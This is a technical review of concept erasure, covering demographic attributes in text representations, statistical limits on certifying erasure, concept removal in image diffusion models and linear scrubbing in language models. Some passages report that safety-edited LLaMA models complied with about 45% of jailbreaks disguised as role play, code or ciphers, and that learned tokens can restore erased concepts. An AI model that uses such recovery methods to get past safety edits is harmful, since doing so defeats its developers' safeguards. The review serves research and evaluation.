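Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a failed probe can be misleading. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and used adversarial training to hide the author's race, gender or age. In every setting, the adversary's accuracy at predicting the hidden attribute fell to around 50%, the level expected from guessing on their balanced data.

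They then froze each network and trained a new classifier on its vectors, with the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

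On balanced data, 63.1% accuracy implies a leak of at least 0.05 bits. For gender and age, adversarial training had removed very little.

Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the networks had removed the attributes only from the tweets they trained on, but new classifiers could recover the attributes from those tweets too. On 166,000 unseen tweets, accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task was 59.7%, higher than before. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries together lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, and no method removed the leak. One likely reason the new classifiers did better than the adversary is that they trained on a fixed network, while the adversary had to keep up with one that was still changing.

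They advise against trusting the adversary's score and recommend a separately trained classifier, preferably tested on unseen data, though that classifier can also miss remaining information about the concept.

### Patterns too fine to detect

Suppose Z is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Divide this interval into m equal cells, with a coin toss assigning each cell to one of two groups. A person's group, A, is the group of the cell that contains their Z. Anyone who has the list of each cell's group can read A from Z without error, so Z leaks essentially a full bit about A.

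A tester has n examples but not the list. If no two examples fall in the same cell, their labels are independent coin tosses, exactly as they would be if Z and A were independent. The probability that any two share a cell is at most n²/2m. So if a test raises a false alarm with probability at most α when Z and A are independent, it detects this leak with probability at most

α + n²/2m,

averaged over the possible lists. With 10,000 examples, ten billion cells and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detects the leak at most 5.5% of the time. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the examples don't contain the necessary information. More examples would help with this partition, but a finer one would defeat them again.

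*BET on Independence* (Zhang, 2016) proves a similar result for two continuous variables. For any test and any sample size, there is some strong dependence that the test detects hardly more often than it raises false alarms. In practice, tests can miss even patterns that aren't extremely fine. In one of Zhang's examples, all the points lie on 64 small crosses arranged in an eight-by-eight grid. The pattern is easy to see in a scatterplot of 20,000 points, but many standard tests miss it, including kernel tests, the family HSIC belongs to.

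Training an eraser against a probe removes the patterns that the probe can detect. Any remaining leak is therefore likely to be one that similar probes miss, even though no one expects an eraser to assign groups to cells at random.

Further assumptions make verification possible. For example, if each group's density changes only slowly with z, a very fine pattern cannot exist. Verification is also possible if Z takes few values, because a tester can then count how often each group produces each value. With 1,000 possible outputs and a million examples per group, the tester can typically estimate the best possible reader's accuracy to within about 1.6 percentage points. However, such a Z can keep at most 10 bits of information about X.

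### Certifying how much information survives

A different barrier limits claims about utility. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N examples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. They require the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that, given at least 50 examples, such a method will return at most

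2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With 10,000 examples, this is 34 bits. Each doubling of the sample adds only two bits, so certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion examples.

This is again because the examples rarely coincide. If a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, a sample of N will probably contain no repeats, so it looks the same whether the number of values is finite or infinite.

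This limit matters for I(Z;X), which can be hundreds of bits for a detailed representation, but not for leakage about a two-valued concept, which never exceeds one bit. To certify erasure, a tester needs an upper bound on leakage, and the partition argument rules out a useful one unless the tester makes assumptions about the distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives erasers from theoretical bounds instead of optimising estimates, citing the difficulty of estimating mutual information.

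### Restricting the readers

The question becomes answerable if it concerns only a stated class of readers, V. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that such readers can use as

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z).

Here H_V(A|Z) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in V can achieve when predicting A from Z, and H_V(A) is the lowest achievable without seeing Z. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. If V contains every possible reader, V-information equals mutual information.

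Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate from n examples is off by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The term R measures how well the class can fit random noise, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. B limits how large the log loss can be.

The guarantee is valid but loose. If readers keep their probabilities between 1% and 99% and we want 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.09 bits for the 166,000 tweets in Elazar and Goldberg's training set. That is more than the 0.05 bits implied by their most successful new classifier. The theorem also assumes that the tester has found the reader in the class that does best on the sample. This is feasible for logistic regression, but training a neural network does not guarantee it.

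*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) gives a general limit on how large a class of models a test can rule out, and the limit also applies to probes. Suppose a class of probes can fit any N examples perfectly. Then a test with n examples can rule out a probe in that class that reads the concept perfectly with probability at most α + n²/(2N), where α is the allowed rate of false certificates. If the class can fit a billion examples, a tester with 10,000 examples and α = 5% will succeed at most 10% of the time.

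If no classifier in the class fits all n examples, the tester can always certify a lower bound above zero on the best reader's true error rate. Müller and colleagues show that α times the lowest error rate on the sample is a valid bound. For example, if the best linear classifier is wrong on 40% of the sample and α is 5%, the tester can certify that every linear classifier has a true error rate of at least 2%. They also give a bound for large samples that comes close to 40%.

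But the result covers only readers in V. Processing Z can never increase its mutual information with A, but it can increase its V-information about A. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. In the earlier example with one group on each diagonal of a square, multiplying the coordinates works like decryption, because it lets a linear reader tell the groups apart.

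Xu and colleagues also trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of readers, then tested them with other families. On three datasets of personal records, the other families usually recovered more of the attribute. In one case, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.857 on vectors that hid the attribute from a kernel-based reader.

### When the data or the task changes

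Independence holds for a particular distribution of inputs. In the first section's example, merging x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 hides the group perfectly if all four points are equally common. Suppose a customer uses the same eraser on a population with 40% of people at x1, 10% at x2, 10% at x3 and 40% at x4. The groups are still equally common, but Z now predicts a person's group with 80% accuracy, which no test on the original population could have revealed.

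Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no representation that distinguishes between people at all can guarantee two groups equal rates of positive decisions in every population. Such a representation allows yes-or-no rules that don't give everyone the same answer. For any such rule, one can find a person in one group who gets a "yes" and a person in the other who gets a "no". In a population split equally between people like these two, the first group gets only positive decisions and the second gets none.

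They illustrate this with a designer whose data contains 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch that receives 80 and 37 applications. The example is misleading, because a change in group sizes alone leaves each group's acceptance rate unchanged. The rate depends on which members of each group apply. If the change is small, the damage is also limited, by the same bound that applies to errors in estimating the groups' distributions.

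Lechner and colleagues also consider two tasks on the same population, where the groups have different base rates in at least one task. They prove that if a representation allows perfect accuracy on both tasks, some classifier that uses it will have unequal false positive or false negative rates across the groups on one of them. This is because a perfect classifier for one task can also be applied to the other. If each task's perfect classifier had equal error rates across the groups on the other task, the groups' base rates would have to be equal in both tasks. Their theorem statement omits one harmless exception, where the two tasks have exactly opposite labels. An eraser that makes Z independent of the concept given one task's label must therefore be tested again for each new task.

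In earlier papers that report fair representations, the designers had access to the distribution used to measure fairness, so these results do not contradict those papers. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more positive result for unknown tasks. It guarantees several kinds of group fairness approximately, but can guarantee all of them exactly only when the groups' base rates are equal.

### Counting the directions that an eraser removed

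Some researchers use iterative erasure to estimate how many dimensions a network uses for a concept. They count the directions they have to delete before a linear classifier fails. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this count can change even if the information in the representation does not.

Let S and N be independent, normally distributed numbers, and let the concept be whether S is positive. The representation is X = (S + aN, N), where a is a fixed number. Subtracting aN from the first coordinate always recovers S, so X contains the same information for every value of a.

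If a = 0, a regression-based version of INLP deletes the first coordinate and stops. If a = 1, the regression uses the difference between the coordinates, which is exactly S. Deleting that direction leaves their sum, S + 2N, which still explains about 13% of the variance in the concept, so the procedure deletes a second direction and nothing is left. It deletes twice as many directions as when a = 0, although removing S alone would have been enough in both cases.

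The change was larger in another calculation, where the representation had eight dimensions and the concept depended on two of them. The count was two in the original coordinates but eight in all 200 stretched coordinate systems that Jin and colleagues tried. When they measured angles using the data's covariance, as LEACE does by whitening, the count stayed at two. Measuring angles this way makes the count consistent, but covariance is still a choice of geometry and need not reflect the concept's meaning.

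The number of rounds also depends on the amount of data. In a test with a two-dimensional concept, the procedure should have stopped after one round. It did in all 20 runs with 4,000 examples, but with 500 examples it continued in nine of the 20. With 4,000 examples, mixing the coordinates with a = 1 raised the average from one round to nearly six. So the 300 classifiers that Ravfogel and colleagues used to erase gender from BERT vectors do not show that BERT stores gender in 300 dimensions.

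### What a sound test reports

A sound test uses separate data for fitting the eraser, training new classifiers and scoring them. If a logistic regression trains on the same sample that LEACE used to equalise the group averages, an AUROC of 0.500 follows from the algebra and does not show that the concept is gone. In a simulation by Jin and colleagues, only one of the 1,024 numbers in each representation carried the concept. After they removed the difference between the group averages, estimated from 100 examples, a new classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.881. With an estimate from 8,000 examples, it reached 0.572.

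The published result should then include:

- The kind of erasure claimed, the readers that tested it, and how the researchers chose their settings. Readers need retraining and retuning for each version of the eraser.
- Each reader's score on the original vectors, to show that it could find the concept before erasure.
- The score after erasure, with its margin of error, the number of examples and the score from guessing. A score reliably below chance also indicates a leak, because a reader can reverse its answers.
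- How the result changes with more data, since larger samples can expose a leak that smaller ones miss, as they did for Simai and colleagues' autoencoder.
- Any side information the readers had, such as the task label, since combining it with Z can reveal a concept that Z alone hides.
- The population that supplied the data, so that a user with different data knows to repeat the test.

If a probe scores 50% on 10,000 balanced test cases, its true accuracy on that population is probably no higher than 51%, but a different probe that nobody has tried could still do better.

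## Does a similar limit hold for image generators?

The limits so far apply when a reader tries to infer a concept from a vector. In an image generator, erasure has to stop the model from drawing a concept that someone asks for in words. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similar limit holds here because related concepts overlap inside the model. Its experiments show that current methods damage related concepts, but its proof does not establish that every method must do so.

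### What erasure means for a model that draws

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it gradually, often over 50 steps. At each step, a neural network called a U-Net predicts the noise in the current picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which steer the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. According to *TRACE* (2025), two matrices in each of these layers determine how the words influence the image.

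A model has erased the concept "horse" if no prompt makes it draw a horse, including prompts that omit the word, such as "a jockey at the racetrack". This definition doesn't require the image to be independent of the concept. A model that drew a brick wall whenever a prompt asked for a horse would have erased horses, even though anyone who saw the wall could tell what the prompt had asked for. A model that draws only black squares is again a trivial solution, since it never draws a horse.

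To remain usable, a model that has had the concept "horse" erased should still draw other concepts, especially similar ones such as donkeys, and still combine objects, colours and positions correctly. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) adds a test called selective alignment, which checks whether the model draws the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept. If someone asks for a horse beside a red barn, the barn should still appear.

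Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, sort the erasure methods into three families:

- **Closed-form edits** calculate new cross-attention weights from a formula. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) makes the target's name act like an empty prompt. RECE also searches for other inputs that bring the concept back, and removes their effect.
- **Fine-tuning** changes the weights through further training. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains the model to steer away from the target when a prompt names it. STEREO first searches for artificial words that bring the concept back, then trains the model against them. TRUST trains only the neurons most closely associated with the target.
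- **Intervention during generation** leaves the weights alone. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) pushes each denoising step away from the concept, SEOT alters the prompt's vectors, and SAeUron switches off internal features linked to the target.

### The overlap bound

Wang and colleagues record the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through generation, and average it over all positions in the image. This gives one vector per prompt, called its activation. A concept's activation region is the set of activations from prompts whose images contain the concept. They enlarge every region by a margin ρ and define the overlap coefficient κ as the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

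κ = volume(target's region ∩ all other regions) / volume(target's region).

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the researchers estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept, which are the same for every concept except for the concept word. The estimate is the share of the target's activations that lie close to an activation of some neighbour concept. Two activations count as close if they are no further apart than the median distance between two of the target's own activations. The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

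The bound relates κ to two measures of an edit. The first, ε, is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. The second, γ, limits how far, on average, the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts.

The proof assumes that generation is smooth. For any two prompts, in the original or the edited model, the probability of drawing a concept may differ by at most L times the distance between their activations. It also assumes that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ. The argument has three steps:

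1. A prompt that always produced a horse may now do so with probability at most ε. Its activation must therefore move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. Other concepts occupy a share κ of the horse region, so the proof takes at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts to move this far too.
3. The average movement over all those prompts is then at least κ times that distance:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

To estimate L, Wang and colleagues compared prompts that differed by a synonym, a scene or a concept. The change in probability never exceeded 0.174 times the distance between activations. With that value for L and ε = 0.05, erasing horse requires moving a horse prompt by at least 5.5 units and prompts for other concepts by at least 4.4 on average. Erasing castle requires moving prompts for other concepts by at least 1.5 on average. When TRUST erased horse, it moved horse prompts by 15.8 units on average,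 prompts for related animals by 8.8, and prompts for castles and cars by 3.1.

If κ is above zero, the bound is positive even at ε = 0. Wang and colleagues conclude that no method can erase an overlapping concept perfectly and leave the activations of all other concepts unchanged.

### Where the proof falls short

Step 2 converts a share of the target's region into a share of other concepts' prompts, and the two can differ greatly. The experiments use 65 concepts, so there are 64 besides horse, and seven of these are its neighbours. If only those seven overlapped with horse, they would make up 11% of the prompts for other concepts, not 81%, even with all their prompts inside the horse region. The bound would fall from 4.4 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume this step and say it holds when activations are spread roughly evenly within each region, but an even spread would not change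 the 11% in this example.

The proof has a more serious gap for prompts that lie near the horse region but never produce a horse. Step 1 forces a prompt to move only if the model drew a horse for it before the edit. The proof extends the same minimum movement to nearby activations "by continuity", but a continuous movement can shrink to zero over a short distance. Two prompts with similar activations at one layer can also differ elsewhere in the network, so an edit can affect them differently.

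A hypothetical eraser shows that the gap matters. Suppose it replaces every prompt that could produce a horse with "a donkey in a field" and passes all other prompts to the original model unchanged. It never draws a horse, and it satisfies the smoothness assumption because it only does what the original model did for some prompt. It also moves every prompt that always produced a horse by at least 1/L, or 5.7 units. But if no prompt for another concept could produce a horse, γ is zero, whereas the bound requires at least 4.7 for perfect erasure.

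The smoothness assumption does support a weaker result. If g(p) is the probability that prompt p produced the target before the edit, p must move by at least (g(p) − ε)/L whenever g(p) is above ε. Damage to other concepts is therefore unavoidable only where their prompts already produce the target, as "mare" and "a jockey at the racetrack" do but "donkey" usually does not. Building the imaginary eraser would require knowing in advance what every prompt could produce, so overlap may still explain why real methods cause damage.

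The proof also relies heavily on a single layer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this layer alone does not determine the image, because information also reaches the output through other connections. They treat L as a constant for the whole network, but they estimated it only by comparing prompts in the unedited model. SEOT suppressed 82.6% of targets on average, yet its effect on activations was too small to measure at the layer where the researchers compared displacements across targets. Such a small movement could not have suppressed the target if the smoothness assumption held there with a moderate L.

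Nor does a moved activation imply a damaged image. Smoothness means that a small movement has a small effect, but a large movement may also have a small effect. When the target was dog, ESD moved neighbour prompts by 235 units and kept 93.5% of the original accuracy on them. STEREO moved them by 257 units and kept 1.8%. For castle, ESD moved neighbour prompts further than STEREO did, 128 units against 76, but kept 83% of the accuracy while STEREO kept 32%. (These distances are larger than those above because the researchers did not average over positions.)

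Even if someone repaired the proof, the overlap bound would be a different kind of limit from the ceiling H(X|A), which is measured in bits and follows from the definition of perfect erasure. The overlap bound measures distance at one layer and depends on an estimated constant, on how edits spread, and on the model. For castle, the estimate of κ is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in the later model SDXL. A different network might store the same concepts with less overlap, but no network can avoid the base-rate bound.

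### What thirteen methods did

The experiments are more informative than the proof. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, targeting dog, bear, horse, cat and castle separately. They used direct prompts that name the target, indirect prompts that give only its usual context, and prompts for neighbours and unrelated controls. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigned each image to one of the 65 concepts.

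The erasure score is the percentage of images from direct prompts that CLIP did not label as the target. The neighbour score is the accuracy on neighbours as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

| Method | Family | Erasure | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| RECE | Closed-form | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 |
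| EraseDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning | 99.8 | 18.0 |
| SEOT | During generation | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| SAeUron | During generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | During generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SAFREE | During generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |

No method averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbours. TRUST came closest. The figure of 99.8 for STEREO appears to be an error, since its scores on the five targets average 98.5, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Most methods did most of their damage to neighbours, and all except STEREO kept more than 85% of the original accuracy on unrelated controls.

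Tests with direct prompts understate how much of a concept remains after erasure. With indirect prompts, 58.7% of the original model's images showed the target concept. That rate fell to 24.5% after SEOT, 3.5% after STEREO and 0.5% after SLD.

Results on some targets were much better than the averages. SEOT scored 98.0 on erasing castles and 98.2 on their neighbours, and AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1. ESD scored 97.9 and 81.3 on snake, one of five targets the researchers added for a smaller test. Castle and snake have the lowest estimates of κ, at 0.27 and 0.37, which fits the view that overlap makes erasure harder.

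### Is a Labrador a neighbour of a dog?

STEREO provides the clearest evidence that damage increases with overlap, because it erased every target almost completely. But all five neighbours of dog (puppy, Labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are themselves dogs, so a model that no longer draws dogs for any prompt has to stop drawing them too.

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours that are examples of the target | Neighbour score after STEREO |
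|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | At most 1 of 6 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 |

In the third column, only domestic cats count as cats, and pandas but not koalas count as bears. This column ranks the targets in the same order as κ, so the falling scores may partly reflect successful erasure. For dog, robust erasure by definition requires a score near zero.

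The erasure score has the opposite fault. CLIP chooses one label from a list that includes "Labrador", so if a model responds to "a dog" with a picture that CLIP labels "Labrador", the test counts "dog" as erased.

The five added targets help separate the two explanations, because nearly all their neighbours are examples of the target. For instance, snake's neighbours are all snakes, and car's are all cars. The average neighbour score over four methods still fell as κ rose, but only from 65.0 for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 for car (κ = 0.83). Overlap may have its own effect, but it is small in this comparison.

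Wang and colleagues also tested the bound against how far neighbour activations moved. For each of the five targets, they calculated the value of L that would make the bound equal STEREO's result. The values ranged from 0.0032 to 0.0035, which they interpret as a sign that STEREO operates close to the bound.

However, they took κ from the middle layer and the distances from a later one, whereas the theorem requires both from the same layer. At the later layer, their estimates of κ are 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.91 for bear and 0.76 for dog. With these estimates, L ranges from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle, so the close agreement disappears. The rank correlation between κ and STEREO's distances also falls, from 0.9 to 0.6.

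The estimate for castle is particularly unstable, ranging from 0 to 0.39 across six layers at the midpoint of generation. At the middle layer, it is 0.77 after ten steps and 0.20 after forty. Wang and colleagues rely on the order of the targets, which is more stable than the values. The order can suggest which concepts will be harder to erase, but calculating the bound requires a numerical value.

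### Evidence from other tests

The definition of ε covers every possible prompt, so testing a fixed list of prompts can only give a lower bound on it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) searched for better ways to bring erased concepts back. They erased ten objects and three artistic styles, then used 100 pictures of each concept to learn a vector for an artificial word that would make the edited model draw that concept.

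| Method | Target drawn, ordinary prompt | Target drawn, learned word | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| ESD, whole U-Net | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that these methods destroy knowledge of the concept, while UCE and ESD mainly redirect the model when a prompt names the concept.

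The learned word carries information from the 100 pictures, so tests that use it may overestimate how much of the concept remained in the weights. But a test that used no pictures also recovered concepts. The researchers added extra noise during generation and kept the best of 24 attempts. The version of ESD that edits only cross-attention then generated the target 30.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% for STEREO.

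The most thorough methods again caused the most damage, but here it extended to unrelated concepts. For example, erasing Van Gogh's style with gradient ascent or STEREO also changed pictures of churches. Broad edits are a more likely explanation than overlap between closely related concepts, which seems unlikely here.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) required that erasing "car" also remove "red car" but keep buses and trucks. Across six methods, accuracy on the concepts to erase fell from about 92% to between 23% and 35%. Accuracy on the concepts to keep also fell, from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for those closest to the target. This supports the claim that erasure damages neighbouring concepts, since the concepts to keep don't include examples of the target, such as red cars.

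Erasing a broad category often failed almost completely. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced one at least 91% of the time, compared with 96% before. Erasure also made attributes more likely to move to the wrong object. When a prompt gave an attribute to the object targeted for erasure and named a second object, the second object took on the attribute 35% of the time before erasure and 52% to 61% afterwards. For instance, a model with "bench" erased produced a wooden bird when prompted for a wooden bench and a bird.

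Some methods do far less damage than others with similar erasure scores. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that had been edited with different methods to remove nudity. They tested how well each model combined colours, shapes, positions and numbers of objects. They also rewrote 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man", and tested whether each model still followed the rewritten prompts.

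| Method | Nudity prompts suppressed | Change in composition score | Change on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |
| ResAlign, utility version | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | −4.0% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% |

EraseDiff and ResAlign both suppressed every nudity prompt, but ResAlign did much less damage, so most of EraseDiff's damage was avoidable. Still, every method that suppressed at least 99.5% lost more than 11% on the rewritten prompts, while UCE lost under 2% with slightly weaker erasure. The last few points of erasure therefore did the most damage here, as they did for Obliviator's text embeddings. These scores come from a fixed set of prompts, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that UCE's erasure may look much weaker under a determined search for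 ways to recover the concept.

A method can also reduce damage by deciding which part of the target to remove. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, start from an earlier method, AdaVD, which removes the component of each cross-attention value vector along the target's vector t. That vector contains features shared with other concepts, such as the general look of a cartoon. Their method, CARE, replaces t with

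d = (BᵀB/M + λI)⁻¹ t,

where the rows of B are the vectors of M concepts to keep. The inverse shrinks the directions in which those concepts are strong, much as LEACE uses covariance to choose a smaller edit. A large λ gives AdaVD's direction again, while a small one protects more of what the concepts share.

When erasing Snoopy, CARE lowered the match between images and the name from 28.5 to 19.4, slightly further than AdaVD's 20.3. It also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse less, scoring 4.4 against AdaVD's 5.7 on FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images. But when Upman and colleagues used CARE to erase both characters together, Mickey's match fell only from 26.6 to 22.6, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.9. Protecting shared features can therefore leave some of the target behind. The match scores also measure a weaker goal than the overlap bound's, which requires erasure for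 every prompt.

### Newer image models

Wang and colleagues repeated part of their study on SDXL, using only ESD and three targets. The neighbour score was 90.9 for cat, 85.0 for castle and 77.1 for dog, the order that the κ estimates predict (0.65, 0.72 and 0.92). Erasure scores, which cover only prompts that name the target, were 99, 91 and 77. Despite considerable overlap, cat and castle exceeded both marks that no method's average reached on the older model.

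FLUX, a more recent model, replaces the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image together. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layer to edit, so methods built for Stable Diffusion often remove a concept only partly. When Wang and colleagues adapted ESD to FLUX, neighbour scores fell to between 35.6 and 40.5, while unrelated controls stayed above 95. Castle's neighbours scored only slightly higher than dog's.

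It is unknown whether overlap explains this damage. The closest available estimate of κ on FLUX was near 1 even for an airplane and a teapot, so it could not distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. ESD's training settings also differed between models, so the larger losses on FLUX are hard to attribute to the model itself.

Other methods suit this kind of model better. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) reports that adding a single steering vector during generation erases celebrities, artistic styles and nudity from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 while preserving image quality. Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so nobody yet knows whether κ predicts the damage from erasing a person, a style or harmful content.

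## What does the limit mean for language models?

Perfect erasure hides a concept only from a reader who sees just the erased vector. A running language model has many other vectors. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds one vector for each, and updates these vectors over dozens of layers that also pass information between tokens. Erasing the concept at one point leaves the text, the earlier layers and often the other tokens' vectors unchanged.

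### Why one edit is not enough

If an eraser edits only the last token's vector at layer 10, layer 11 can copy the concept back from the other tokens. Editing every token's vector separately prevents this, but two vectors that each hide the concept can still reveal it when combined, as Y and A xor Y did in the review example.

An eraser could avoid this by making all the vectors at one layer jointly independent of the concept. Anything the model computed from those vectors alone would then also be independent of the concept. But the representation X would be the whole sequence of vectors, and its distribution is even harder to estimate than a single vector's. The guarantee would also have to cover each new token, because the layers below the edit still process the original prompt.

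Linear erasure is easier to undo. Two normally distributed groups that both average 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, already meet LEACE's condition of equal averages. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, a common step in neural networks, the averages become 0.40 and 1.20. A linear classifier can then detect the concept again.

### Erasing at every layer

*LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which applies linear erasure at every layer in turn. It fits an eraser to the vectors entering the first layer, edits them, runs the layer, and fits a new eraser to the result. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model could fail because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. INLP is unsuitable because it deletes so many directions that using it at several layers turns the model's output into gibberish.

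The researchers erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and measured prediction loss on another 4.2 million. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions at each layer. They also tried SAL, an older linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The losses are in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

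| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
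| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting random directions added at most 0.09 bits, while scrubbing with LEACE added between 1.04 and 2.93. The paper describes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

The size of the loss is harder to interpret because it combines the value of the erased information with damage to the model's processing. Three of the scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. Missing information cannot explain this, because a model with no information about the context could still match that predictor. The later layers kept their old weights, so they were probably mishandling vectors unlike any in their training. The LEACE paper similarly attributes SAL's larger losses to collateral damage.

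They also erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect on predictions was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. They conclude that the concept matters most in layer 11. Another possible explanation is that later layers can rebuild the concept from what is left after an early edit, but only one layer remains to do so after layer 11.

*LEACE* suggests building scrubbing into training, but notes that the model might learn to store the concept nonlinearly instead. It also conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation contains the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to identify what to remove. The conjecture is about computing time, and it is compatible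 with the earlier proofs that a good eraser exists because those proofs assume that the distribution is known.

### Erasing harmfulness

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, treat safety training as concept erasure, with A as the harmfulness of a request. They studied LoFiT and ReFT, two methods that learn small changes to a model's internal vectors. When trained on ordinary safety data, a LLaMA model edited by either method complied with at most 6% of plain harmful requests but about 45% of jailbreaks, which disguise the request, for example as role play, code or a cipher.

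In a plot of the model's vectors, the boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts was curved. Yang and colleagues argue that linear interventions fail because of this curve. They also offer a theorem that perfect erasure is impossible in the nonlinear case. According to the theorem, any non-constant eraser whose output is independent of the concept A must change the vectors more than replacing them all with their average would.

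The theorem is false. Let X = (A, Y), where A and Y are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The eraser that outputs (0, Y) is perfect and has a mean squared change of 1, compared with 2 for replacing every vector with the average, (0, 0). The proof assumes that if Z is independent of A, then Z is constant for each value of A. Independence requires only that Z have the same distribution for each value of A, and here Z = (0, Y) still varies with Y. The theorem also places no condition on how the network encodes the concept, so it would rule out the linear cases that the paper accepts as feasible.

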